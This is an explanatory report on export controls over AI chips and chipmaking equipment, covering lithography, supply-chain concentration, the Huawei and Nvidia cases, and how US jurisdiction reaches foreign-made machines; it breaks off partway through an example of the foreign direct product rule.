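# Export controls on chip fabrication and chipmaking equipment

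## How AI chips are made, who makes them, and how export controls work

Export controls are rules that require companies to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical help abroad. The United States uses them to slow China's progress in advanced computer chips, especially those that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some controls cover finished AI chips, while others cover the factories that make chips on contract and the machines they use. The Netherlands and Japan, which build many of these machines, have their own controls.

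An export control on chipmaking works only if the country imposing it, or an ally, holds a production step that the target cannot easily replace. Chipmaking has several such steps, spread over a handful of countries.

### From design file to wafer

Most AI chips are designed by "fabless" companies, such as Nvidia, AMD and China's Huawei, which pay other companies to manufacture them. Their engineers use specialised design software. In 2022, US firms earned 72% of world revenue from design software and licensing and 46% from chip design itself, according to estimates in a staff memo of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026).

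The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC of Taiwan is by far the largest, and SMIC is the largest in China. Samsung and Intel manufacture their own chips and also take outside orders. A chip factory, called a fab, can now cost tens of billions of dollars to build and equip.

A fab starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon up to 12 inches across, and builds many chips on it at once, layer by layer. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography (printing chip patterns with light), describes the cycle for a single layer in its *Strategic report* for 2025. First, a deposition machine lays a film on the wafer, such as a conductor or an insulator. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer. The lithography machine then shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the layer's blueprint, and shrinks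 the image onto the wafer. Baking and developing fix the pattern in the resist. An etching machine removes the unwanted material with reactive gases, leaving the circuit pattern. For some layers, the fab also bombards the wafer with ions to adjust how the silicon conducts. Finally, the fab strips off the leftover resist and begins the next layer.

The whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. Small errors add up over that time, so fabs also need inspection and metrology machines. These check whether each new layer lines up with the one beneath it and search for defects among millions of printed patterns. Without them, a fab would discover mistakes only when the finished chips failed.

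### Two ways of printing

Lithography gets the most attention in export policy because it sets the smallest feature a fab can print. The relation is known as the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest printable structure. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect and focus, and k₁ is a factor that accounts for other optical and process techniques that engineers use. Shorter wavelengths and larger numerical apertures give finer patterns.

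DUV immersion lithography shines deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) through a film of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains that the water raises the numerical aperture, which could not otherwise exceed 1, to 1.35. The smallest features printed at this wavelength are 38 nm, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which the machine generates from droplets of molten tin. Most materials, including lenses, absorb this light, so the machine directs it with very smooth mirrors inside a vacuum chamber. The standard model has a resolution of 13 nm, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines.

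EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the light used in immersion lithography, but the mirrors of the standard EUV machine have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, about a quarter of the immersion lens's. By the formula, resolution therefore improves only about threefold, which allows one exposure to print eight or nine times as many features in the same area. A fab without EUV can recover part of the difference by multi-patterning, which means printing one layer in several passes, but this requires more masks and steps and creates more chances for error.

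Fabs use EUV machines only for the most intricate layers. Older DUV machines still print most of the layers in the world's chips, so a fab that makes the newest chips needs both types.

### Nodes, dies and yield

The industry sorts manufacturing technology into process nodes, such as 7 nm or 3 nm. The number labels a generation and is not a measurement of anything on the chip. According to ASML, a machine with a resolution of 13 nm prints the critical layers of "3 nm" chips. The density of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, is a better way to compare processes. Nvidia's Rubin processor uses a TSMC process called N3P, which fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, compares this with 113 million for N+3, the best process that SMIC has in mass production.

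"Advanced" has a wider meaning in export policy than in the industry. When the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated the equipment trade, it counted logic chips as advanced if they were made at 16/14 nm or below. For memory, it set the threshold at roughly 18 nm for DRAM, the fast working memory of computers, and at 128 layers for NAND, the flash memory that stores data when the power is off. US rules use similar thresholds. Foundries were already selling 16 nm chips around 2015, so a fab that is legally "advanced" may be several generations behind TSMC.

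A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and yield is the share of dies that work. Defects occur more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die, so yield falls exponentially as die area increases.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its most capable AI chip in 2025, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies, because TSMC reportedly made many of the older ones while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. If a process left 0.2 defects per square centimetre (an invented number, to show the arithmetic), about 26% of the 665 mm² dies would work, against 45% of the 400 mm² dies, and the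 same wafer would give about 70% more working silicon. However, each chip with the smaller dies has less silicon to compute with.

### Memory, packaging and testing

A logic die does the arithmetic, but it sits idle unless data reaches it fast enough. Leading AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking DRAM dies. The stacks and the logic die sit side by side on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, and thousands of short connections run between them. Ordinary memory on a circuit board moves data far more slowly.

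Lithography machines can't print a logic die larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power also use the interposer to connect several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in a package that customers buy as one chip.

Before assembling a package, workers cut the finished wafers into dies and test them. Testing matters more as packages grow, because one faulty part can waste all the others. The best-known method for joining logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is TSMC's CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

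In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies, Epoch AI estimates, but more than 90% of its HBM and CoWoS packaging, measured by value. Phones and ordinary computers used much of the rest of the logic dies. Memory and packaging therefore limited these designers more than logic dies did that year. A country that could mass-produce good logic dies would still be short of AI chips if it could not get the memory to go with them.

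### Who holds each stage

TSMC earned 75% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung had 6% and SMIC 5%. These shares cover every kind of chip that foundries make, including old and cheap ones, so they understate TSMC's share of the newest nodes. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, puts the company's share of the most advanced chips at more than 90%. The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts Taiwan's share of advanced chips at about 90%. These figures depend on the definition of "advanced", but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* likewise reports that TSMC has the vast majority of capacity at 3 nm and 5 nm and essentially controls CoWoS.

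Intel and Samsung are closer to TSMC in technology than in volume. Both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Being first has not yet brought them large orders. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* attributes this to yield, reporting that Samsung's is too low below 5 nm to attract big customers and that Intel does not expect normal yields on its 18A process until 2027. The same article gives Intel 6% of the foundry business, but it uses a broader definition of the market, so that figure is not comparable with TSMC's 75%. AI chips also tend to use a process one node behind the newest phones and laptops. Rubin is a 3 nm-class product, and TSMC has no rival of comparable size at that node.

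Three companies supply nearly all HBM. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix of South Korea held 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18% (the shares are rounded). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). A change of leader would change little for export policy, since both companies are South Korean.

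CXMT, China's largest memory maker, competes in the wider DRAM market, from which HBM makers draw their dies. Its share of DRAM revenue rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 10% a year later. In the third quarter of 2026 it slipped to 9%, behind Samsung at 38%, SK Hynix at 29% and Micron at 21%, according to Counterpoint figures reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Revenue is an unreliable measure of output here because industry sales reached almost five times their level of a year before, mostly through higher prices. Counterpoint expects more pressure on CXMT's share as its rivals ship expensive new HBM, so the share could fall even if CXMT makes as many chips as before.

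China is strongest in the less advanced parts of the supply chain. According to a House Energy and Commerce Committee memo, it had 21% of world capacity for making chips of all kinds in 2022, just ahead of Taiwan's 19%, though it is weak in the newest chips. China also produces more of the raw materials for chips than any other country. In ordinary packaging and testing, it had 38% of world capacity in 2021, ahead of Taiwan with 19% and the United States with 5%. Packaging and testing take a lot of labor and less skill than fabrication, so companies moved them to places with lower wages. Packaging AI chips is a different kind of work, and TSMC does most of it.

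Behind all the fabs stand five equipment companies, the toolmakers, with an estimated 80 to 85% of the equipment market between them. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes what each one sells:

- ASML, in the Netherlands, holds about 83% of the lithography market. Canon and Nikon of Japan compete with it in DUV machines, mostly for older nodes.
- Applied Materials, in the United States, has products in most segments except lithography.
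- Lam Research, also American, concentrates on etching, deposition and cleaning.
- Tokyo Electron, in Japan, overlaps with Lam and also makes the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop the pattern.
- KLA, in the United States, makes inspection and measurement machines.

Chinese chipmaking equipment companies had 3.2% of the world market and 14% of their home market in 2023, mainly in tools other than lithography machines. Both shares had more than doubled since 2020.

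ASML in turn buys its lenses, mirrors and other critical optics from a single company, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, and has used Zeiss optics in every lithography machine since the late 1980s. ASML tells its investors that if Zeiss stopped deliveries for long, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". A Chinese lithography company would have to match Zeiss as well as ASML.

Governments can also track lithography machines far more easily than chips, partly because there are so few of them. ASML sold 327 lithography systems in 2025, while chips number in the millions and are small enough to carry in a suitcase. An EUV machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and fabs depend on the toolmakers to maintain and service their machines.

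### The parts of an export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the country's export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Its basic tool is a list of machines, chips, software and technical information, described by what they can do. For each item, the rules set out which destinations require a licence, meaning official permission to export it. A licence requirement that applies to every buyer in a country is called a countrywide control.

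BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence, even when other companies in the same country could buy the same goods freely. The intended use of a product can trigger a licence requirement by itself. For instance, US rules limit what American citizens and companies may do to support advanced-node fabs in China, and ASML notes that these limits apply even when the equipment does not come from the United States.

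When a US company receives an order for an etching machine from a fab in Shanghai, it has to check whether the machine's specifications put it on the item list for China, whether the buyer is on the Entity List, and whether the fab will use the machine for advanced-node production. If any of these is true, the company needs a licence. Otherwise, it can normally ship the machine without one.

BIS can still approve exports that require a licence. It judges applications under a licensing policy that it sets for each rule or listed company, and the effect of the licence requirement depends on that policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows good reason for an exception. Other policies call for a case-by-case review. SMIC is the standard example of a company that could still receive licensed exports while on the Entity List. The House Select Committee on the CCP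 found that BIS added SMIC to the list in 2020 with a permissive policy and afterwards granted licences to export chipmaking equipment to it.

Most disputes over equipment involve a choice between restricting sales to named companies and restricting sales to a whole country. Newer DUV immersion machines are under countrywide restrictions, while older ones can be sold to China except to certain named companies. The committee wants countrywide restrictions on far more equipment because, it argues, Chinese chipmakers evade company lists by buying through other companies. This is a serious weakness of lists, since BIS cannot list a firm until it knows the firm's purpose. But countrywide controls also block sales to fabs that make chips for cars and washing machines, so toolmakers lose that business too.

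An ASML machine built in the Netherlands needs a Dutch export licence if it is an EUV system or one of the more capable DUV immersion systems. The Dutch government extended its controls to certain metrology and inspection machines in January 2025, and that November the European Union added some of the Dutch controls to its own control list. The United States also claims authority over some foreign-made products under its foreign direct product rule, because American technology, software or equipment was used to make them.

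The table pairs each stage of production with the country that dominates it and the main control on supplies to China.

| Stage | Leading country | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | United States | US licence for the most capable AI chips and some design software |
| Advanced logic fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC) | US foundry due diligence rule, which presumes that advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips unless shown otherwise |
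| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | US countrywide licence requirement |
| Packaging for AI chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | Conditions for packaging firms in the foundry due diligence rule |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML), with German optics | Dutch licence for EUV and specific DUV immersion machines; no EUV sales to China |
| Deposition, etching and inspection machines | United States and Japan | US and Japanese licences for advanced machines; Entity List licences for named buyers |

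## Why controls on chip designers leave gaps

The best-known US controls stop Nvidia and its American rivals from selling their most powerful AI chips to China. But Chinese companies still want the computing power, and they can order chips from a Chinese designer such as Huawei instead.

The number of chips a Chinese designer such as Huawei can deliver depends on its foundry and its memory supplier, and a ban on Nvidia's sales restricts neither. If a foreign foundry accepts Huawei's orders, the ban may only shift the foundry's business from one customer to another. If all foreign foundries refuse, Huawei can turn to a foundry in China, whose output depends on the machines it can buy. If a government wants to limit China's computing power, and not just Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, its controls have to reach at least as far back in the supply chain as chipmaking equipment.

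The United States restricted Huawei in stages between May 2019 and August 2020, and the first stage did not cover the foundry that made its chips.

### How Huawei lost its foundry

BIS added Huawei and 68 affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. By then HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, was designing the Ascend AI chips and the Kirin processors used in Huawei's best phones, and TSMC manufactured both in Taiwan.

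A week later TSMC announced that it would keep supplying Huawei. According to the Taipei Times (2019), its spokesperson, Elizabeth Sun, cited an internal assessment and an outside American lawyer's opinion that TSMC's products contained less than 25% US-origin software and technology. The 25% figure comes from the de minimis rule, under which the United States claims authority over foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content. A foundry could use American machines throughout its fab and still stay below that share. Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department Modifies “Direct Product Rule”* explains that chips below the threshold were outside US jurisdiction unless the foreign direct product rule covered them, and in 2019 that rule was too narrow to do so.

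TSMC therefore kept making Huawei's chips for another year. The listing hurt Huawei in other ways. Its new phones lost access to Google's services, and its shipments outside China were down 27% in the second quarter of 2020. But Huawei still had enough processors to become the world's largest phone maker that quarter. It shipped 55.8 million phones and overtook Samsung, according to Caixin's *Huawei Says Supply of Flagship Chipsets to End Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020).

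BIS changed the foreign direct product rule on 15 May 2020. The U.S. Department of Commerce complained in *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* that Huawei was getting around the Entity List by ordering its chips from overseas foundries that used US equipment. After the change, a foreign foundry needed a US licence to deliver chips made to Huawei's designs with certain American machines. Foundries had 120 days to deliver chips already in production.

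TSMC complied at once. On TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), held on 16 July, its finance chief said that the company had taken no new Huawei orders since 15 May and did not plan to ship any wafers to Huawei after 14 September. An analyst asked whether TSMC would consider building an advanced production line without American content, even over five or ten years. Chief executive C.C. Wei replied that technical progress would then be "extremely difficult" and that TSMC was not trying. Other customers took much of the capacity Huawei had used, which limited the lost revenue, and TSMC still forecast revenue growth of more than 20% for 2020.

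The May rule covered chips made to Huawei's designs, but Huawei could still buy chips that another company had designed. On 17 August BIS extended the rule to foreign-made chips produced with US software or technology whenever a listed Huawei company was the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. It also added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) that Huawei had been working through third parties.

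Ten days earlier, Yu Chengdong, the head of Huawei's consumer business, had said that Huawei would be unable to produce its flagship processors or its chips with AI capabilities after 15 September. Yu also regretted that Huawei had invested in designing chips but not in manufacturing them. Gartner (2022), a market research firm, found that HiSilicon's revenue fell by 81%, from $8.2 billion in 2020 to $1.5 billion in 2021, and called this a direct result of the sanctions. World chip sales grew by 26% in 2021.

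These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect. Huawei had good reason to take as many wafers as it could before the September deadline, and an analyst on TSMC's July call expected high shipments in the third quarter, so 2020 revenue was probably above normal. The figures are also weak evidence about AI chips in particular, since HiSilicon's main product was phone processors. Even so, stockpiling cannot explain a fall of four-fifths. In 2021 HiSilicon still had its engineers and designs, but it had lost access to a company able to make its chips.

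Despite the cut-off, TSMC discovered in October 2024 that chips it had made for another customer had ended up with Huawei, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). Huawei also turned to Chinese manufacturing, as Yu had called for, mainly at SMIC. Limiting Huawei's chip supply therefore also depended on controlling the machines in SMIC's fabs.

### Performance limits and redesigned chips

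The Huawei rules targeted one company. In October 2022 the United States added limits on AI chip exports to all of China, based on the chips' performance. Designers can respond to any numerical limit by building a chip just below it, as Nvidia did twice.

The 2022 limit applied only to chips that exceeded two thresholds, for processing power and for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. In China, Nvidia instead sold the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600. The slower exchange matters when thousands of chips train a model together, but the A800 was otherwise nearly as good as the A100.

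In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange threshold and relied on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

The rule also limited performance per square millimetre of silicon, so that companies could not get around it by combining many small chips. In response, Nvidia made the H20, which performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below one of the licensing thresholds, 2,400. But the H20's memory delivers data faster than that of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. How fast a trained model runs often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so the H20 was far more useful for running models than its TPP suggests.

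In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China. That summer it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put this into effect in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the seller meets certain conditions. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20, which is far below both thresholds. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the bureau named, has a TPP just under 21,000. More powerful chips still face a presumption of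 denial in most cases, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

The fee took the form of a 25% tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips had to enter the United States, where the tariff applied, before going on to China.

Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In August, Beijing allowed the first deliveries under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that US licences were understood to allow each buyer up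 to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts sales of these chips to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October. It also repeats a Reuters report that some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion would be $4,000 apiece, and an H200 costs several times that, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

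The halt did not come from a refusal in Washington. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had been pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. BIS acted against this on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for chips that the seller knows will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass the chips on, but it has an exclusion for qualifying American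 companies.

### Whether to sell chips while withholding machines

Almost everyone in the American debate wants to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines from China, but the H200 decision brought out a disagreement about whether the United States should sell China chips at the same time.

Supporters of sales argue that every Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre takes an order away from Huawei. They say this leaves Huawei and SMIC with less money to invest and less practice making AI chips, and keeps Chinese programmers writing software for Nvidia's products. In their view, Nvidia's sales complement equipment controls, which limit the supply of Chinese chips, by reducing demand for those chips. Kessler argued that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", in a statement quoted by ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.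 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Opponents reply that Chinese fabs already sell every AI chip they can make. If so, an imported chip adds to the computing power of Chinese AI companies without displacing a Chinese-made one, while the United States is trying to keep its lead in AI.

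A little arithmetic shows where the two sides part. Suppose that Chinese companies want D chips, Chinese fabs can make at most K, and imports supply M, with all chips equally powerful. The total that China gets is

M + min(K, D − M)

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. Take invented values of 3 million for D and 1 million for K. Without imports, China gets 1 million chips. With 600,000 imported chips it gets 1.6 million, and the Chinese fabs still sell their entire output. Imports would start to displace Chinese chips only above 2 million.

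In 2026, China looked much more like the country in this example than like one with chips to spare. Demand for computing power was growing, and companies were looking for capacity abroad as well as at home, so the stock in Hong Kong would have made a real difference. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to China. Another 600,000 would raise China's total by about half, although the chips differ in power and the count leaves many owners unidentified.

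The supporters' better argument is about later years, because K can grow. Orders today help to pay for the next fab, and every Chinese laboratory that adapts its software to Huawei's chips makes them easier for the next laboratory to use. Imports could slow this growth even while Chinese fabs are selling everything they make. The effect depends on how much Chinese chipmakers need the revenue, and the Chinese government is willing to pay for many of them to expand regardless of what Nvidia sells.

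Beijing's conduct in 2026 gives some support to each side. It restricted imports of chips that Chinese companies badly wanted, which suggests that its officials agree with supporters of Nvidia's sales that the sales would hurt domestic chipmakers. But Beijing's power to restrict imports also means the sales cannot weaken those chipmakers as supporters intend. Washington can only decide how many chips to offer, while Beijing can let them in when Chinese fabs fall short and restrict them if imports grow large enough to threaten Huawei.

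If the aim is to limit China's computing power, chip controls and equipment controls reinforce each other. Banning Nvidia's chips without controlling equipment would give Huawei a protected market and the means to supply it. With equipment controls but no chip ban, China would make fewer chips of its own, but Nvidia could make up the shortage. The better the equipment controls worked, the more computing power each imported chip would add. The case for selling chips while withholding machines is stronger if the aim is to earn American revenue and keep China using American software. Much of the argument over the H200 is about which of these aims should come first.

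### What concentration makes possible

The concentration of chipmaking in a few companies gives the US government leverage, as TSMC's quick break with Huawei showed. Researchers who work on international AI agreements also value this concentration because it could make such agreements easier to enforce. Several proposals would limit the training of very powerful AI models, and governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce such a limit. Chips are hard to find once they have been sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Counting chips as they leave the factory is much easier when there are only a few factories to watch.

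Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for such agreements. Six include tracking chip production and three include fab inspections, but only two include export controls on fab equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors follow each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Any fab that inspectors cannot track would have to stop production, and governments would normally refuse to let chipmaking machines leave the system. They judge that this would be technically sufficient today, partly because nobody could secretly build a fab that could make leading AI chips. If much smaller amounts of computing power became dangerous, simpler fabs would be enough and secret ones would become feasible, though hidden data centres would become a problem sooner.

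Barnett (2026) reaches a similar view in *The Closing Window*, which examines how governments could lose the ability to impose an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt. Barnett expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold, as long as the supply chain stays concentrated, and thinks its dispersal would be difficult to reverse. A new way of making AI chips without huge fabs could also disperse production, but new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

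Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more worried about timing. Some proposals rely on chips that record or limit their own use, and nobody has built these to the standard a treaty would need. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use. The total is five and a half to eight years, which Ansari thinks is about as long as chip production will stay concentrated enough for these proposals to work.

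These assessments deal mainly with what is technically possible, and Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Those problems are considerable because most of the sites to be monitored are outside the United States. Inspectors would need consent from Taiwan for TSMC's fabs, from South Korea for most HBM production, and from the Netherlands for ASML's factories. The US government faces the same difficulty with its export controls. It can threaten to cut off a foreign company from American technology, but it cannot inspect a factory in Hsinchu as it could one in Arizona.

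The United States has tried to bring some of this production home. TSMC announced its first advanced American fab on 15 May 2020, the same day BIS restricted TSMC's sales to Huawei. The original plan was for 20,000 wafers a month, about 2% of TSMC's capacity at the time, though the company has since greatly expanded the plan. Moving production to the United States gives the US government more direct control and does little harm to monitoring, since the same company runs the fabs.

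Growth in China's own production does more to undermine the concentration of chipmaking. Export controls slow that growth by denying Chinese fabs machines, which keeps advanced production in a few places for longer. But they also give China a strong reason to build a supply chain that no foreign government can shut off, as Huawei's losses in 2020 did. An agreement that included China could put inspectors in SMIC's fabs. Without one, the United States and its allies can make those fabs less productive, but they cannot count the chips the fabs produce.

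## How US law reaches foreign factories and machines

ASML may need the US government's permission to sell an immersion scanner built in the Netherlands to a buyer in Shanghai, even if the machine never enters the United States. SIA (2024), the trade association of the US chip industry, described the chip controls of October 2022 as unilateral. The controls covered exports from the United States, the activities of Americans, and shipments between foreign countries of goods made with American technology.

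The legal basis is the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces. BIS has jurisdiction over any item "subject to" the regulations, but the exporter needs a licence only if a further rule requires one for that item, buyer or destination. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* extends jurisdiction to everything inside the United States and to American-made goods anywhere. Foreign-made goods can also be covered under the de minimis rule, which depends on the American parts they contain, or the foreign direct product rule, which depends on the technology and tools used to make them. Separate limits apply to "US persons", even when the goods they handle are outside US jurisdiction.

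A single sale can illustrate the three routes. Suppose ASML ships one of its more capable immersion scanners from the Netherlands to a Chinese fab that makes 7 nm logic chips, for €60 million. (All amounts in this example are invented.) ASML needs a Dutch export licence in any case, but under the US regulations a foreign licence does not exempt a company from US licence requirements.

### Counting American parts

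The de minimis rule compares two values:

US share = value of controlled US content / value of the finished product

Content is "controlled" if it would need a US licence to go to the same destination on its own. For China and most other countries, a product comes under US jurisdiction if its share of controlled content exceeds 25%. The threshold is 10% for Cuba and for countries the US designates as sponsors of terrorism. The manufacturer calculates the share and must keep a record of its method.

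If the scanner contains €9 million of controlled American parts, they make up 15% of its value, and BIS has no jurisdiction under the de minimis rule. ASML could raise the amount to €15 million, or 25%, without changing the result. TSMC relied on the same threshold when it continued to supply Huawei in 2019.

For some products, BIS has set the threshold at zero. One example is an older class of immersion scanner that the buyer will use to make advanced logic chips. Any controlled American content brings such a scanner under US jurisdiction, unless the country that first exported it has put these machines on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, so the zero threshold no longer applies to their exports. If the Dutch government took the machines off its list, the zero threshold would apply again without a new US decision.

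### Tracing American technology and tools

The foreign direct product rule has no value threshold. It is a family of rules, which BIS (2022) gathered into one section of the regulations. Timewell (2026), a Japanese consultancy, counted eleven of them in October 2026, including the one that cut Huawei off from TSMC.

Under each rule, a product comes under US jurisdiction only if it fits a product description and meets a condition about its destination, buyer or use. A product can usually fit the description in either of two ways. It may result directly from listed US technology or software, as when a toolmaker builds a machine from controlled American technical data, or it may come from a foreign plant with a "major component" that itself results from US technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single American etching machine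 can be enough to make the chips that a Taiwanese fab produces with it fit the description.

The conditions about buyers and uses generally depend on what the seller knows or has reason to know. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that a seller has to investigate before going ahead. One is an order for chipmaking machines from a distributor that has no factory, since suppliers normally customise or install such machines for the final user.

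### Restricting what Americans do

Since 12 October 2022, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) has required US persons to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain chips in China. US persons are American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone inside the United States. Support includes shipping goods to an advanced-node fab, arranging the shipment and servicing machines there. The requirement applies if the person knows what the fab makes, and again there is no minimum value.

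When the rule took effect, an American engineer at ASML would have needed a US licence to install the scanner, but a Dutch colleague doing the same work would not have. A year later, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) exempted individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in allied countries, including the Netherlands. The engineer could then install the scanner without a licence, unless another rule required one for the scanner itself. The limits still apply to American companies, including ASML's US subsidiaries, and to Americans who work for Chinese chipmakers.

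### What a breach costs

The penalties are the same for all three routes. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For the hypothetical scanner, the civil penalty would be €120 million.

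BIS can also bar a company from dealing in goods under US jurisdiction, or put it on the Entity List. Either penalty could harm a toolmaker that needs American parts more than a fine would. If a machine was delivered in breach of the rules, companies that know this are not allowed to install, service or upgrade it. BIS expects them to investigate if they are unsure whether the buyer had the necessary licence.

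### One chip is enough

By late 2024 BIS had concluded that Chinese chipmakers were still buying machines from outside the United States that depended on American technology. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) added two product rules for chipmaking equipment.

The equipment rule covers a short list of the most capable machines when they are sent to any buyer in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Footnote 5 rule covers a longer list, including less capable machines and some specially designed parts, but only for certain buyers. It is named after a footnote that BIS attaches to particular companies on the Entity List, such as chipmakers that produce or might come to produce advanced-node chips. The rule applies if one of these companies is a party to the sale, or if the goods will go into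 equipment that the company makes or orders. By April 2026 it also applied to companies at any plant in China that produced advanced-node logic or DRAM chips, whether or not BIS had listed those companies.

Both rules added another way for American input to count: the machine only has to contain something that came from a plant with American tools. In the case of the scanner, the reasoning runs as follows:

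1. The scanner contains chips, for instance on the circuit boards that control it.
2. The plants that fabricated, packaged and tested one of those chips used at least one essential machine that results from US technology.
3. That machine is a major component of its plant, so the chip is a product of American technology.
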